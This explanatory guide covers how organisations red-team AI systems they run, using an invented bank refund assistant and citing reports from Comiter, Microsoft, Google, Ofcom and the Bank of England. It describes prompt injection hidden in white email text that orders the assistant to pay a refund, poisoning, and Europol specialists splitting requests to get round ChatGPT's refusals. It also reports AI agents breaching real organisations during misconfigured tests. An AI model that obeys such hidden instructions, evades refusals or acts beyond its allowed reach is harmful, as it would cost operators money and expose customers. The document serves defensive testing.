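# Red teaming of AI systems by their operators, with police and think tanks consulted on the damage an attack could do

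## What the exercise is for and where the idea comes from

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it on purpose, with permission, to learn how it fails before someone hostile does. The practice came to AI from the armed forces and computer security. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) write in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that few people in AI had heard of it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet.

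Companies that build AI models do most of the red teaming reported in the news, but organisations that only use AI have reason to do it too. A bank or police force that runs an AI system wants to know whether someone could make it misbehave, and what the consequences would be. It can test the first by attacking the system, but the consequences are harder to see from inside the organisation. The people who understand them best may be detectives who investigate fraud, academics who study such attacks or analysts at a think tank.

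In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Comiter (2019) suggested that organisations attack their own AI systems and consult outsiders, such as police and think tanks, on the damage an attack could do, as one step in deciding whether, and how far, to rely on AI for a given job. Marcus Comiter was then a doctoral candidate in computer science at Harvard and a fellow of the university's Belfer Center, which published the report that August. Much of the report rests on the observation that good results in ordinary use are weak evidence of how a system will hold up against an enemy. A machine-learning system learns patterns from a finite set of examples, and an attacker can produce endless variations that the examples never covered.

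Suppose a bank has an AI assistant that reads customers' emails and can grant refunds of up to $500 without human approval. Its managers may have months of figures showing that the assistant handles honest requests well, but those figures cover almost nothing about how it handles emails from thieves.

### Why the supplier's tests are not enough

The example bank is an operator, meaning an organisation that runs an AI system in its own work, whether or not it built the model. It bought the language model from a supplier, the company that provides the model or AI product. The supplier may well have spent months attacking the model before selling it, so the bank's managers might reasonably ask why they should pay for the same work again.

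The bank's own red teaming would not repeat the supplier's tests. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) defines an AI model as only the mathematical object that comes out of training, and an AI system as the model plus everything around it, including the software that prepares its inputs, the sensors, the hand-written rules and the hardware. The supplier's testers had the model but not the bank's customer records, its refund tool or the rule that lets small refunds through without a clerk, all of which would interest a thief.

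Testing each part separately does not solve this problem. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it counts as AI. Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. At the example bank, a model that faithfully follows written requests and a refund tool that promptly pays what the assistant tells it to pay are both good products. If the bank connects them and lets strangers write the requests, it has a problem that neither manufacturer could have found alone. The paper also notes that suitable controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts.

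A further difficulty is that many operators adjust a supplier's model with their own data, or run a version that the supplier keeps updating. Musser and colleagues warn that in such settings an attack or defence that works on one version may fail on another. A supplier's clean result from the spring may therefore be a poor guide to the model the bank is running in the autumn.

Some evidence suggests that system-level testing is neglected. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional cybersecurity red teams. All the AI papers described exploiting an AI component, but none reported scanning and breaking into the surrounding software. None of the cybersecurity papers described exploiting an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect record of what testers do, and companies keep many results private. Still, Majumdar and colleagues also conclude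 from their reading of the field that testers concentrate on models and overlook how models interact with users and other software. *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo for the incoming US administration from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, includes the people who work alongside the AI in the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker can target.

Comiter had a blunter reason for not leaving security to suppliers. He was writing about police forces that buy facial recognition off the shelf, and he called it unwise to assume that private companies were taking the necessary steps, or even could, because they had a poor record on ordinary cybersecurity. He added that a small police force has too little buying power to demand better. His inference from the companies' record was fair in 2019, but it is weaker now that the large model companies run their own red teams. The argument from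 the joined-up system applies even to conscientious suppliers because it does not depend on negligence.

### How attackers make an AI system fail

An input attack manipulates what an AI system is given so that it produces the output the attacker wants. Comiter's usual example is a few pieces of tape placed on a stop sign so that a self-driving car's software classifies the sign as a green light. The attacker does this without breaking into anything, and the car's software may be in perfect order. A human driver would see a slightly vandalised stop sign. With digital images, the changes can be too small for the eye to notice.

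A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the data or process used to build the AI system so that the finished product is flawed from the start. Comiter imagines a face-recognition lock that should admit Alice and keep out Bob. If Bob can get into the training data and replace some of Alice's pictures with his own, the lock will identify him as Alice and open. Operators have difficulty checking for this in a model they bought because they seldom see the training data, so the supplier's own checks are useful. Operators can check any data they add themselves.

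Prompt injection is an input attack that hides instructions in text a language model reads, such as an email or web page. For example, a thief emails the example bank about a late card payment. Further down, in white text on a white background, the thief adds that the bank has already approved a $480 refund and that the assistant should pay it now. A person opening the email sees only the complaint. The assistant receives all of the text and may pay the thief, because language models have no fully reliable way to distinguish their operator's instructions from instructions in the material they are working on.

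How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker has access to. Comiter explains that an attacker with a copy of the model can use textbook methods to generate input attacks automatically. Someone with only the training data can build an imitation of the model and practise on that, because attacks that fool the imitation often fool the original. Someone who can see only the system's outputs can use those to develop attacks, and an attacker with none of these can use trial and error. The example bank's assistant answers anyone who writes to it, so a thief can try one wording after another and read the replies.

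A flaw in ordinary software is usually a programmer's mistake that another programmer can correct. Comiter argued that weaknesses of this kind in AI come from how the systems learn and that nobody could patch them. Six years later, Sinha and colleagues wrote that many of the best-known ones still had no known fix. They observe that researchers have studied doctored images for over a decade but have made little progress in making image classifiers resistant to them. Musser and colleagues add that a repair, where one is possible, may require expensive retraining, and that the retrained model may do its normal work less well. An operator who finds a weakness may therefore have to change the things around the model, such as the refund limit, or use the model for fewer tasks.

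### Red-team exercises and tabletop exercises

A red-team exercise is an authorised attempt to make a system fail as a real attacker would, in order to find and fix weaknesses. The US standards agency, NIST, defines the target of a *red team exercise* in its glossary as the organisation's mission or business processes. That wording suits an operator. The example bank's testers would be trying to get money out of the bank, not just to make the assistant say something foolish.

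A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants say how they would respond to an invented incident as it unfolds, without attacking any system. The *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends an informal, unstressful setting and a facilitator who gives the players news of the incident and asks what they would do next. At the example bank, the news might be that forty customers' refunds have gone to accounts nobody recognises, and the players might include the head of fraud, a press officer and a detective. The discussion can be useful even if nobody has shown that such a theft is possible, but it is not evidence that it is. To find that out, the bank has to attack the assistant.

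The "red" in "red teaming" comes from war games. According to Majumdar and colleagues, blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy in the Prussian army's *Kriegsspiel*, and the think tank RAND used red for the Soviet Union in Cold War simulations for the US government. Computer security had a similar exercise by the early 1970s, when a "tiger team" from MITRE and the US Air Force looked for security flaws in Multics, an early time-sharing computer system, according to the history site Multicians.

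Security exercises have long paired discussion with attack. RAND ran a cyber-conflict exercise six times between January and June 1995 and used it to collect the views of senior people from government and industry, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*. Two years later, the US military combined discussion and attack in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. According to Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, part of the scenario came from a tabletop game about attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight cities, and a National Security Agency team then actually broke into the computers of US Pacific Command. The FBI took part in that team.

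### The suitability test

Comiter wanted regulators to set up AI security compliance programmes, modelled on the security rules for card payments. The programmes would be compulsory for government and for high-risk private uses, and optional elsewhere. An early step in each programme would be the suitability test, five questions about whether and how far an organisation should use AI for a task.

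| Question | What the organisation asks | At the example bank (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Value | What economic and social benefit does the system bring? | Customers get small refunds in minutes |
| Ease of attack | How easily could an adversary carry out an attack? | Anyone with an email address can try |
| Damage | How likely is an attack, and what would come of it? | Thieves get money, and perhaps customers' details |
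| Opportunity cost | What would be lost by not using AI? | Refunds take days, and the bank needs more clerks |
| Alternatives | Could something other than AI do the job at similar cost? | A web form with fixed rules might |

Weighing the answers together is supposed to yield a level of AI use, from full autonomy through human oversight to no AI at all. As the table shows, value and opportunity cost are hard to tell apart, and an organisation that adds them up separately will count the same benefit twice.

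Comiter brings up red teaming in his discussion of damage, which he defines by the likelihood of an attack and its ramifications. In one sentence of a report of about eighty pages, he says that entities "may wish" to conduct red-team exercises and consult law enforcement, academics and think tanks to understand that damage. The placement is slightly odd, since most people would expect a red team to tell them how easy an attack is. Under ease of attack, though, he discusses things that an analyst could work out on paper, such as whether the training data are public. For example, if an air force trains software to recognise enemy aircraft by radar, the software is easy to attack however well the air force guards its data, because the enemy owns the aircraft and can collect the same radar signatures.

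Testers at the example bank who persuade the assistant to agree to a false refund learn something about how easy an attack is. Because the exercise is placed under damage, they must also find out whether the money leaves the bank, how many times the trick works before a clerk notices, and whether a similar email brings back somebody else's account details. A successful test shows that an attack is possible, but gives little evidence of how likely anyone is to try it. A police officer who knows what local fraud gangs are doing this year can help judge that likelihood, although turning such knowledge into a range of costs is a separate job.

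The academics on Comiter's list, which starts with the police, deserve more attention than they usually get. Comiter does not explain what each group would contribute, but in 2019 there was a good reason to ask researchers. Even four years later, Musser and colleagues reported that attacks on AI had mostly happened in research settings, with only some evidence of criminals using them. The police probably had few cases to draw on in 2019, and the people who had seen the attacks work were largely the researchers who had invented them.

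"May wish" is weak language, and seems deliberately so, since the sentence before it tells organisations what they *should* assess. An organisation could pass the suitability test without attacking anything or consulting anyone. But Comiter also wants regulators to consider how much effort went into the test when they decide who is to blame for a successful attack, and suggests they might treat a company that made an honest attempt more leniently. He asks organisations and regulators to apply the test to systems already in use as well, which would include the example bank's assistant that pays refunds. Systems that prove too vulnerable should be updated promptly, and in some cases taken offline until that is done.

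### A filter that fails

To show how the test works, Comiter applies it to software that removes extremist posts from a social network. The filter is valuable but easy to attack. He expects little damage from an attack, which at worst would make the filter ineffective, and he considers that no worse than never having installed one. There were few alternatives, because users were sharing more than three billion images a day across the internet, too many for human reviewers to check. He concludes that AI suits the task, provided that the network periodically audits posts by hand and brings in more human reviewers when it finds signs of an attack.

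The claim about damage compares a broken filter with never having had one, which leaves out what changes when a network installs a filter. The network may employ fewer reviewers, and parents may worry less about what their children see. Suppose that without a filter, reviewers catch 40 of every 100 extremist videos. The network then buys a filter that catches 90, and cuts its reviewers until they would catch only 5 by themselves. An attack that makes the filter miss every video now lets 95 through, compared with 60 before the network had a filter.

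Much of the evidence against Comiter's view comes from his own report. Earlier in it, he describes content filters as in many respects the "only line of defense" against extremism online, and says that successful attacks would leave important parts of society defenceless. He expects such attacks to go unnoticed, because nothing crashes and no alarm sounds. Advertisers also relied on filters. AT&T, Disney and others boycotted YouTube when it failed to filter sexual comments on videos of children. Comiter reports that after the 2019 New Zealand shooting, Facebook's software automatically removed 1.2 million of 1.5 million known uploads of the video, and the company needed other techniques for the remaining 300,000. A network that had neglected those other techniques would have been unable to remove the remaining uploads.

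A second gap is that an attacker may want the filter to flag harmless content rather than miss harmful content. Comiter lists destroying trust in a system as one aim of attackers, who might, for instance, set off so many false alarms that its owner switches it off. Someone who could make a filter delete honest news reports during an election would do harm, at least until somebody noticed, that an unfiltered network would not suffer.

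None of this overturns his verdict on the filter. A network with billions of images and no other way to check them would probably want the software even if its failure were much worse than he allows, and the hand audits he recommends would catch some attacks that would otherwise go unnoticed. But an operator cannot take the shortcut of assuming that the worst case is a return to how things were before the system. It has to find out what people have stopped doing since the system arrived.

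### When an attack produces an action

In most of the examples from 2019, an AI system labels something, and then other software or a person acts on the label. The system might classify a post as extremist or harmless, or match a face to a name. Some particular products already acted on their own. A self-driving car acts on its labels within a fraction of a second, and Comiter mentions attacks in which a sound makes a voice assistant do something. Many operators now run agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out through tools such as an email account or a payment system.

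By 2025, Sinha and colleagues counted AI agents, along with chatbots and self-driving cars, as typical AI systems. They listed prompt injection, poisoned data and doctored images among the technical risks that red teams must learn to handle. They also pointed to agents' growing contact with the real world, mainly because they worried about software departing from its developers' intentions without any outside help. They thought that risk was very small at the time, but the same contact is also useful to a thief.

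For the example bank, a defeated assistant is plainly worse than no assistant. When it fails, the bank pays out money it would otherwise have kept, whereas a failed content filter only leaves up a post that would have stayed up without the filter. The $500 limit caps the size of each refund but not the number of refunds. Comiter's middle course, in which AI assists human decisions without replacing them, would help. If a clerk had to approve every payment, a successful prompt injection would produce only a wrong recommendation. But the bank would have to pay for the clerk's time and rely on the clerk to read the four-hundredth request of the week as carefully as the first.

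## Setting the scope: which system, which attackers, which harms

Before anyone attacks the example bank's assistant, the bank has to decide what the testers may attack, which attackers they should imitate and what would count as success. These decisions go into the rules of engagement, the written terms that also cover how and when the testers may attack and when they must stop. A wide scope gives the testers more chances of finding something important, but a narrow one lets them test more thoroughly for the same money and limits the harm if the exercise goes wrong.

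Experienced red teams differ on whether to start with the attacker or the harm. Google's AI red team first defines who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, then works out how they might get it (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026, *How Google Does It*). Microsoft's team, which has tested more than 100 AI products, recommends starting with the harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). The team thinks testers who start with attack techniques are less likely to find anything that matters outside the test.

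For an operator with one system to test, it is probably easier to start from the possible harms than from the possible attackers, because its managers already know what they most need to protect. Both approaches usually lead to the same plan, since the money a bank wants to protect is also what a thief wants to steal. But a list of attackers would miss harm that nobody intends. Microsoft's testers therefore also imitate ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

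### The system boundary

The narrowest scope is the model alone. Testers can cheaply send it thousands of prompts without touching a customer's account, and when an attack works they know which component failed. They can also skip attacks that require abilities the model lacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of instructions disguised in base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits. Large models can often read such text, but a small one may not understand it at all, so testing a small model this way would probably waste time.

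But a test of the model alone, like the supplier's tests, leaves out everything the bank has connected to the model. In one of Microsoft's exercises, testers chained several weaknesses until they could extract users' private data. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a company has built the model into a product and given it the ability to act.

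The widest boundary includes staff. Ordinary penetration tests, which look for technical weaknesses, often examine one system in isolation. According to the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), they do not show how a whole organisation would withstand a targeted attack. At the example bank, the clerk who reads the refund log could determine whether a theft stops after five payments or runs for a month. But testing the clerk means deceiving a colleague, and the few managers who know about the test have to keep it secret from the people they work with. A bank that wants to know what an attack would cost still has good reason to include the clerk, because testing the assistant alone would not show how long a theft could continue.

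### The attackers

A useful description of an attacker covers their goal, access, skill and budget. Microsoft's team adds the weakness the attacker exploits and the harm that follows. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a scammer who uses prompt injection to make an email assistant show its user a malicious link.

Testers easily overestimate the skill an attack needs. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 suspicious web pages that had got past an AI filter for phishing (the use of fake messages or sites to steal passwords). The criminals had mostly cropped images, masked parts of them or stretched logos. Microsoft's testers also found that simple tricks often worked as well as mathematically optimised attacks, and sometimes better. If a bank considers only highly skilled attackers, its testers may spend weeks on methods that thieves would not use.

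An attacker's budget is easier to underestimate. An expert told researchers at Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that firms are less likely to fix a flaw that appears only after a long exchange, such as one of more than 20 messages, because ordinary users do not behave like that (*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*, 2024). This reasoning makes sense for a chatbot that might show somebody offensive text, but less sense for a system that pays out money, because a thief can reuse a wording that works. Suppose a thief needs 30 hours to find a wording that gets a $480 refund, which is $16 an hour. If the same wording works fifty times, the thief earns $24,000, or $800 an hour.

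Google's team imitates attackers ranging from foreign governments to criminals, activists and malicious employees. Few operators have the resources to do that, and a bank will probably learn more from three attackers described in detail than from twelve described in a line each. But the exercise gives no evidence about attackers left off the list, so managers should base their choice on something more reliable than their own imagination.

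### Threat-led testing in finance

Financial regulators have a procedure for choosing realistic attackers, called threat-led penetration testing. Specialists first research who might attack a particular firm and how, and testers then imitate those attackers. British regulators have used a version named CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the opening part of its guide for firms. The full guide, the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide*, divides the work into four phases:

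1. In the initiation phase, of about six weeks, the regulator picks out the firm's important business services, whose disruption could threaten the financial system, the firm itself or its customers. The firm proposes the systems behind them, and the two sides agree what the testers should try to do to those systems.
2. In the threat intelligence phase, of about ten weeks, an accredited company looks for anything an attacker could learn about the firm, including leaked documents. It profiles the most relevant attackers and writes scenarios based on real attacks, which the testers turn into a plan.
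3. In the penetration testing phase, of about 14 weeks, the testers carry out the plan on the firm's live systems. Only a small control group inside the firm knows.
4. In the closure phase, of about four weeks, the firm agrees a repair plan with the regulator. Nobody passes or fails.

Every step in the test plan must match a scenario and a system in scope. This keeps testers from pursuing whatever they find technically interesting. Firms must always discuss scenarios with a malicious insider or a compromised supplier, which managers might prefer not to think about.

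The EU follows the same pattern. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 (ECB, 2025). Financial firms subject to its testing requirement must undergo a threat-led test at least every three years (Regulation Tomorrow, *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*, 2025). An EU regulation published in June 2025 sets the criteria for choosing those firms (A&O Shearman, *EU Delegated Regulation on threat-led penetration testing published in OJ*, 2025). Firms can meet DORA's requirements by following TIBER-EU, the ECB's detailed framework for conducting such a test.

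It is unclear whether these tests now cover banks' AI systems. The frameworks allow it, because the scope depends on which services matter, and testers could attack an AI system that supports one of them. But *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), the Bank of England's review of 13 tests, reports mostly familiar weaknesses, such as weak passwords, unpatched machines and help desks that do not check who is calling. It discusses AI as a source of exposure and as a tool for attackers. In May 2026, British regulators also told firms to prepare for faster and more disruptive attacks by people using advanced AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). Banks may not yet use AI for enough of their work to make it a target of these tests. Bruce (2026) reported for Reuters that in April a Bank of England committee thought firms had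 yet to deploy AI agents in ways that threatened the financial system, though it warned that the risk could grow rapidly.

The example bank's refund assistant is probably too minor to be an important business service, so the bank would have to use the method on a smaller scale. The method is also weaker for AI, because CBEST's scenarios concentrate on probable attacks, which specialists identify from past ones. Google's team says real attacks on AI have been rare so far, so it also draws on academic research to anticipate new ones. The example bank could do the same, asking the police and other outsiders who steals from banks and why, and asking researchers how such people might use the assistant to steal.

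### What counts as success

Ofcom distinguishes open-ended exercises, in which testers look for any harmful behaviour, from targeted ones that concentrate on particular harms. Open-ended exercises can reveal problems nobody had thought of, while targeted ones produce measurements that managers can compare with a threshold. One such measurement is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach a stated goal under stated conditions. An operator could give most of the time to targeted attacks and leave the testers a few days for open-ended testing.

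Ofcom advises testers to define the harm in advance, with examples. If the bank's assistant says a refund is on its way but the refund tool rejects the payment, testers might count this as a successful attack, while managers might see a near miss. They can discuss that disagreement more calmly before the exercise than after it.

The wording of their instructions can affect what testers find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some instructions were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others ran to several hundred words and included categories of harm and worked examples.

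To measure the effect, they took instructions from five real exercises and had an AI model rewrite each for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, and the most detailed specified making the poison ricin. This gave 45 sets of instructions. For each set, the same AI attacker wrote 100 attacks and tried them on five openly available models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable results. Another AI model scored every response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

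| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad harm / narrower harm / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of the harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The effect of detail differed by type of harm, which the averages don't show. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions succeeded most often, 22.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that naming a dangerous act triggers a model's refusals, while a broad request can avoid them. They repeated the study with a leading commercial model, first as attacker and then as target, and found the same main patterns.

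All the attackers in this study were AI models, so it does not show how people would respond to the same instructions. The attacks aimed to produce harmful text, not to steal through a payment tool, and one AI judge decided which attacks had worked. The results for examples and definitions are the least reliable, because each of the five original texts either had them or did not, so some other difference between the texts might explain the results. The researchers estimate that the features they measured account for only about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. They call a success rate without its instructions "uninterpretable", which seems too strong. Still, attacks written from instructions with examples succeeded 50% more often than the rest, so a bank comparing this year's exercise with last year's would want to know if the instructions had changed.

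The finding on definitions is in tension with Ofcom's advice to define the harm. One solution is to give the definition to whoever scores the attacks and let some testers work from a looser brief. Feffer and colleagues did not try this, but it would cost the example bank almost nothing.

### A live system or a copy

CBEST and TIBER-EU both call for tests on live systems, although CBEST makes exceptions for legal and ethical constraints. A copy may lack a setting that someone changed in a hurry on the original, and no clerk is watching it for odd refunds. Yet the ECB warns that a live test can crash a critical system or lose, alter or disclose data. On a copy, testers can do all of that and start again. Repetition is valuable with language models because the same attack email may fail nine times and work on the tenth.

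Google takes a middle course by creating synthetic accounts, which belong to nobody, for its testers to attack. An operator can also try hundreds of attacks on a copy of the system, then repeat a few of the successful ones on the live system to see whether they still work and whether anyone notices.

The case for testing a copy of the system is stronger if the testers use AI agents to generate attacks. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), which summarises discussions among firms about AI in cyber defence, reports that people generally consider it riskier to put such AI directly into live networks, and that firms are exploring isolated environments that resemble the live ones. The article is not official guidance, and it concerns AI that looks for weaknesses in a firm's software, but an agent sent to attack a refund assistant raises the same worry.

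### Time and money

Published figures for the length and cost of red-teaming exercises vary widely. CBEST projects take nine to twelve months on average, while Ofcom reports that Google's AI exercises typically last between six weeks and three months. Ofcom also reports that OpenAI had 50 outside experts test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently at about $100 an hour. At that rate, the experts' fees would total between $50,000 and $200,000.

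Ofcom also estimated the staff time needed for a hypothetical first exercise at a social media company whose new chatbot might produce content that encourages eating disorders. The exercise would take 143 person-days, excluding computing and repairs. Planning would take 43 of those days, attacking the chatbot 55, with ten technologists working on it for a week, and analysis and reporting 45. An operator that budgets only for the attacks will not have enough money left to analyse the results.

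Testers with more time can imitate a patient attacker more closely, but Ofcom recommends a new exercise after every major change to a model. For an operator whose supplier updates the model several times a year, three modest exercises may be more useful than one large one. Under CBEST, if the testers are making slow progress, the control group can help them past an obstacle so that they have time to test what lies behind it. The example bank could give its testers the assistant's written instructions on the first day, provided the report makes clear that they did not have to steal them.

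### Permission to attack

A bank cannot authorise an attack on somebody else's systems. Under CBEST, the project cannot move past the hiring stage until the contracts are in place. The testers must also have permission for every system in scope, or they could break the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's law against hacking. Google avoids much of this difficulty by testing only systems that its parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. The example bank could not follow that rule, because its supplier runs the model on a cloud company's servers.

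The bank needs its supplier's written consent to test the model. Ofcom found that some developers prohibit outsiders from red teaming their models, and that testers who go ahead risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no reply and left those models alone. A paying customer has more influence than an academic, particularly before it signs, so the bank should secure a right to test while negotiating the contract. It should also check the cloud host's rules, since a burst of hostile traffic may look to the host like a real attack. The Bank of England allows outside providers to join the control group if they keep the same secrecy.

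Personal data need separate rules. Google never gives its testers access to real customer data, and if they discover a flaw that would expose such data, they must make sure that nobody accesses the data. TIBER-EU calls for a legal review of any plan to collect information about employees or customers, to look for staff passwords or to deceive people by phone or email. Some material is off limits altogether. Ofcom points out that making child sexual abuse images is a crime in Britain, even for a tester checking whether a model would produce them.

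### Stopping rules and isolation

The CBEST control group can halt a test at any time if it fears damage to a system or disruption to an important service. It may also have testers stop once they reach a point from which they could destroy something. That is safer, but the Bank of England acknowledges that the result will not have the same impact as a full test. An operator estimating damage faces the same trade-off. If the example bank stops at the first false refund, it will know that the theft is possible but not how many refunds would go out before anyone noticed.

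Good records make it easier to stop an exercise in time. Google's testers log everything they do, which protects them if something breaks and helps the defenders tell the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, both sides can compare the log with what the defenders noticed.

Events in 2026 showed how badly isolation can fail. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another such test, according to an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, published in August. Both companies were testing how well their models could hack, which is much more dangerous than emailing a refund assistant. But a bank could have a similar accident on a smaller scale if it attacks its assistant with AI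 agents, or if it copies the assistant and forgets to disconnect the copy from the real email server. The copy might then start writing to customers.

Before the exercise, someone other than the person who built the environment should therefore test its isolation by trying to reach the outside world from within it and confirming that the attempt fails. During the exercise, any unexpected connection to the outside should stop the work automatically, because an agent can do a great deal before a manager responds.

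### The example bank's scope statement

The example bank and all its figures are invented. The bank has 300,000 customers, and its assistant answers about 2,000 emails a week, about 400 of them refund requests. The assistant can look up an account, reply to the customer and pay up to $500. It normally pays into the account on file, but it can enter another account number if the customer says the old account has closed. A clerk reads the refund log every weekday afternoon. The bank's scope statement follows.

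The testers may attack the assistant, the software that prepares emails for it, the customer look-up and the refund tool. The clerk is part of the test but does not know about it. The testers work first on an isolated copy containing only invented customers, then make at most 20 attempts on the live assistant from test accounts. An attempt is one email and up to ten follow-up messages. The project lasts eight weeks and uses 60 person-days, with 20 for planning, 25 for attacks and 15 for analysis and reporting. The supplier and the cloud host have agreed in writing.

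| Attacker | Goal | Access | Skill | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | One refund the bank does not owe | An email address and an account | No technical skill | One evening |
| Fraud gang | Many refunds into accounts it controls | Email, the assistant's replies and a stolen list of customers' names | Practised at scams, copies tricks found online | Two weeks and $5,000 |
| Malicious employee | Refunds for accomplices, or customers' details to sell | The refund log and the assistant's written instructions | Knows the bank's procedures | A month of spare time |

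Any of these results counts as a success for the testers:

- A refund that the bank does not owe reaches a test account. A written promise of a refund does not count, though the testers record it.
- The assistant reveals one test customer's details to somebody else.
- Ten false refunds leave the live system before the clerk raises the alarm.

The testers may not do any of the following, and the final report will list these areas as untested, not as safe:

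- Attack the supplier's or cloud host's own systems, the bank's main payment system or any other bank.
- Use real customers' accounts or data.
- Bribe, threaten or coerce anyone.
- Flood the assistant with so many emails that customers have to wait.
- Attempt a poisoning attack. The bank adds no training data of its own and relies on the supplier's checks.

The head of security, the head of fraud and the bank's lawyer form the control group. Any one of them can stop the exercise at any hour, and all three must agree to restart it. The testers must stop at once and call the control group if:

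- a real customer's data appear, or a real account changes;
- a message, payment or connection reaches anyone outside the agreed list;
- test payments on the live system reach $10,000;
- genuine customers wait more than an hour longer than usual for a reply;
- they see signs that a real attacker is at work;
- they find a weakness that a thief could use on the live system that day.

In the last case, the bank lowers the refund limit or makes another quick repair, and the testers continue on the copy, which still has the weakness. Similarly, under CBEST, if a firm repairs a serious flaw that the intelligence specialists found, the testers can act as if it were still there, so that warning the firm early does not put them at a disadvantage.

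The limit on live payments restricts what the bank can learn. If all 20 attempts bring in a refund and the clerk never raises the alarm, the bank will know that a thief could take up to $10,000 unnoticed, but not how many more refunds the thief could get before being stopped.

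## Choosing outside advisers: police, academics and think tanks

The example bank's scope statement is partly guesswork. Its managers decided that a fraud gang would spend two weeks and $5,000 attacking the refund assistant, but none of them has direct experience of fraud gangs. The police, academics and think tanks that Comiter suggested consulting may know more.

The bank needs its advisers before testing starts, to correct its assumptions about the attackers, and again once there are results, to help work out what a real attack would lead to. A detective can say far more about likely losses after hearing that the assistant paid six false refunds in one evening than after hearing only that the bank uses AI. The bank should arrange both conversations at the start, because a detective or professor may not be free when the results are ready.

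### Police

Investigators see what criminals do after they break into a system. According to the FBI's September 2026 cyber strategy, its investigations identify the people behind attacks, their tools, their shell companies and the routes their money takes. One FBI team works with banks to freeze fraudulent transfers and helps return hundreds of millions of dollars to victims each year.

A thief who gets a $480 refund from the example bank into an account still has to get the money out, often through a money mule, a person who lets criminals use their account. A fraud detective may know how long such payments usually stay in the first account, and therefore how quickly the bank would have to notice a theft to recover anything. Detectives also meet victims, so they may know how long it takes someone to clear their name after a criminal has borrowed money with their stolen details, a harm that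 never appears in the bank's accounts.

A detective knows much less about the bank's systems, and perhaps little about language models. The bank's testers can find out in an afternoon whether its assistant would obey an instruction hidden in white text, so the bank should not ask a police officer that question.

Police learn mostly from reported crimes, which is a more serious limitation. Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, said in September 2026 that some companies hesitate to involve the bureau after a breach, according to CyberScoop's *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information*. The theft that the example bank fears probably goes unreported even more often, because each loss is under $500 and a bank that does not realise an email tricked its assistant will record an ordinary refund. If a detective has never heard of such a case,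 the bank has learned little about how often it happens.

The bank can partly fill the gap from other sources. It can look through its own disputed refunds and ask other banks through an information sharing and analysis centre, an industry body whose members exchange warnings about attacks. It can also use victim surveys, in which researchers ask a sample of the public about crimes they suffered, including those they never reported. These surveys still miss thefts that the victims have not noticed.

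Police sometimes choose not to share what they know. Leatherman described weighing whether to warn victims now or run an operation against the attackers 90 days later. He said the bureau's approach was to "share until it hurts", but an officer from any force may still have to keep quiet about a gang under investigation.

Police who give advice want early reports and evidence in return. In its strategy, the FBI asks every field office to build direct relationships with local businesses before a crisis, so it has reason to welcome a bank's call about a hypothetical theft. The officer will reasonably expect another call if such a theft happens. Managers should decide beforehand whether they would report it and who would make the call.

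The choice of police unit also matters. Much of the FBI strategy is about foreign governments, ransomware gangs and attacks on critical infrastructure. A regional fraud squad may know more about a series of $480 refunds.

Useful questions for the police include:

- Who is stealing from organisations like ours this year, and how do they choose their targets?
- How do they get the money out, and how long does it take?
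- How much effort do they put in before they give up and try somewhere else?
- What happens to the people whose names and accounts they use?
- What evidence would you need from us, and how soon?

The bank should ask whether the officer has seen what each answer describes or only thinks it could happen. The officer's opinion is still worth hearing, but it is not evidence of what criminals do.

### Europol's workshops and the FBI's Countershift campaign

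Police forces have studied crime involving AI for several years. In early 2023, the EU's police agency, Europol, held workshops on what criminals could do with ChatGPT. According to its public account of the workshops, *ChatGPT* (2023), the participants were Europol's own specialists in organised crime, cybercrime, counterterrorism, operational analysis and information technology. They tried the chatbot themselves, so they could discuss its actual answers.

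The specialists found a wide range of criminal uses for ChatGPT. For example, someone with basic English could use it to write a convincing fraudulent email, without the bad spelling that had often given such emails away. The specialists could also easily get around its refusals to write harmful code by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps.

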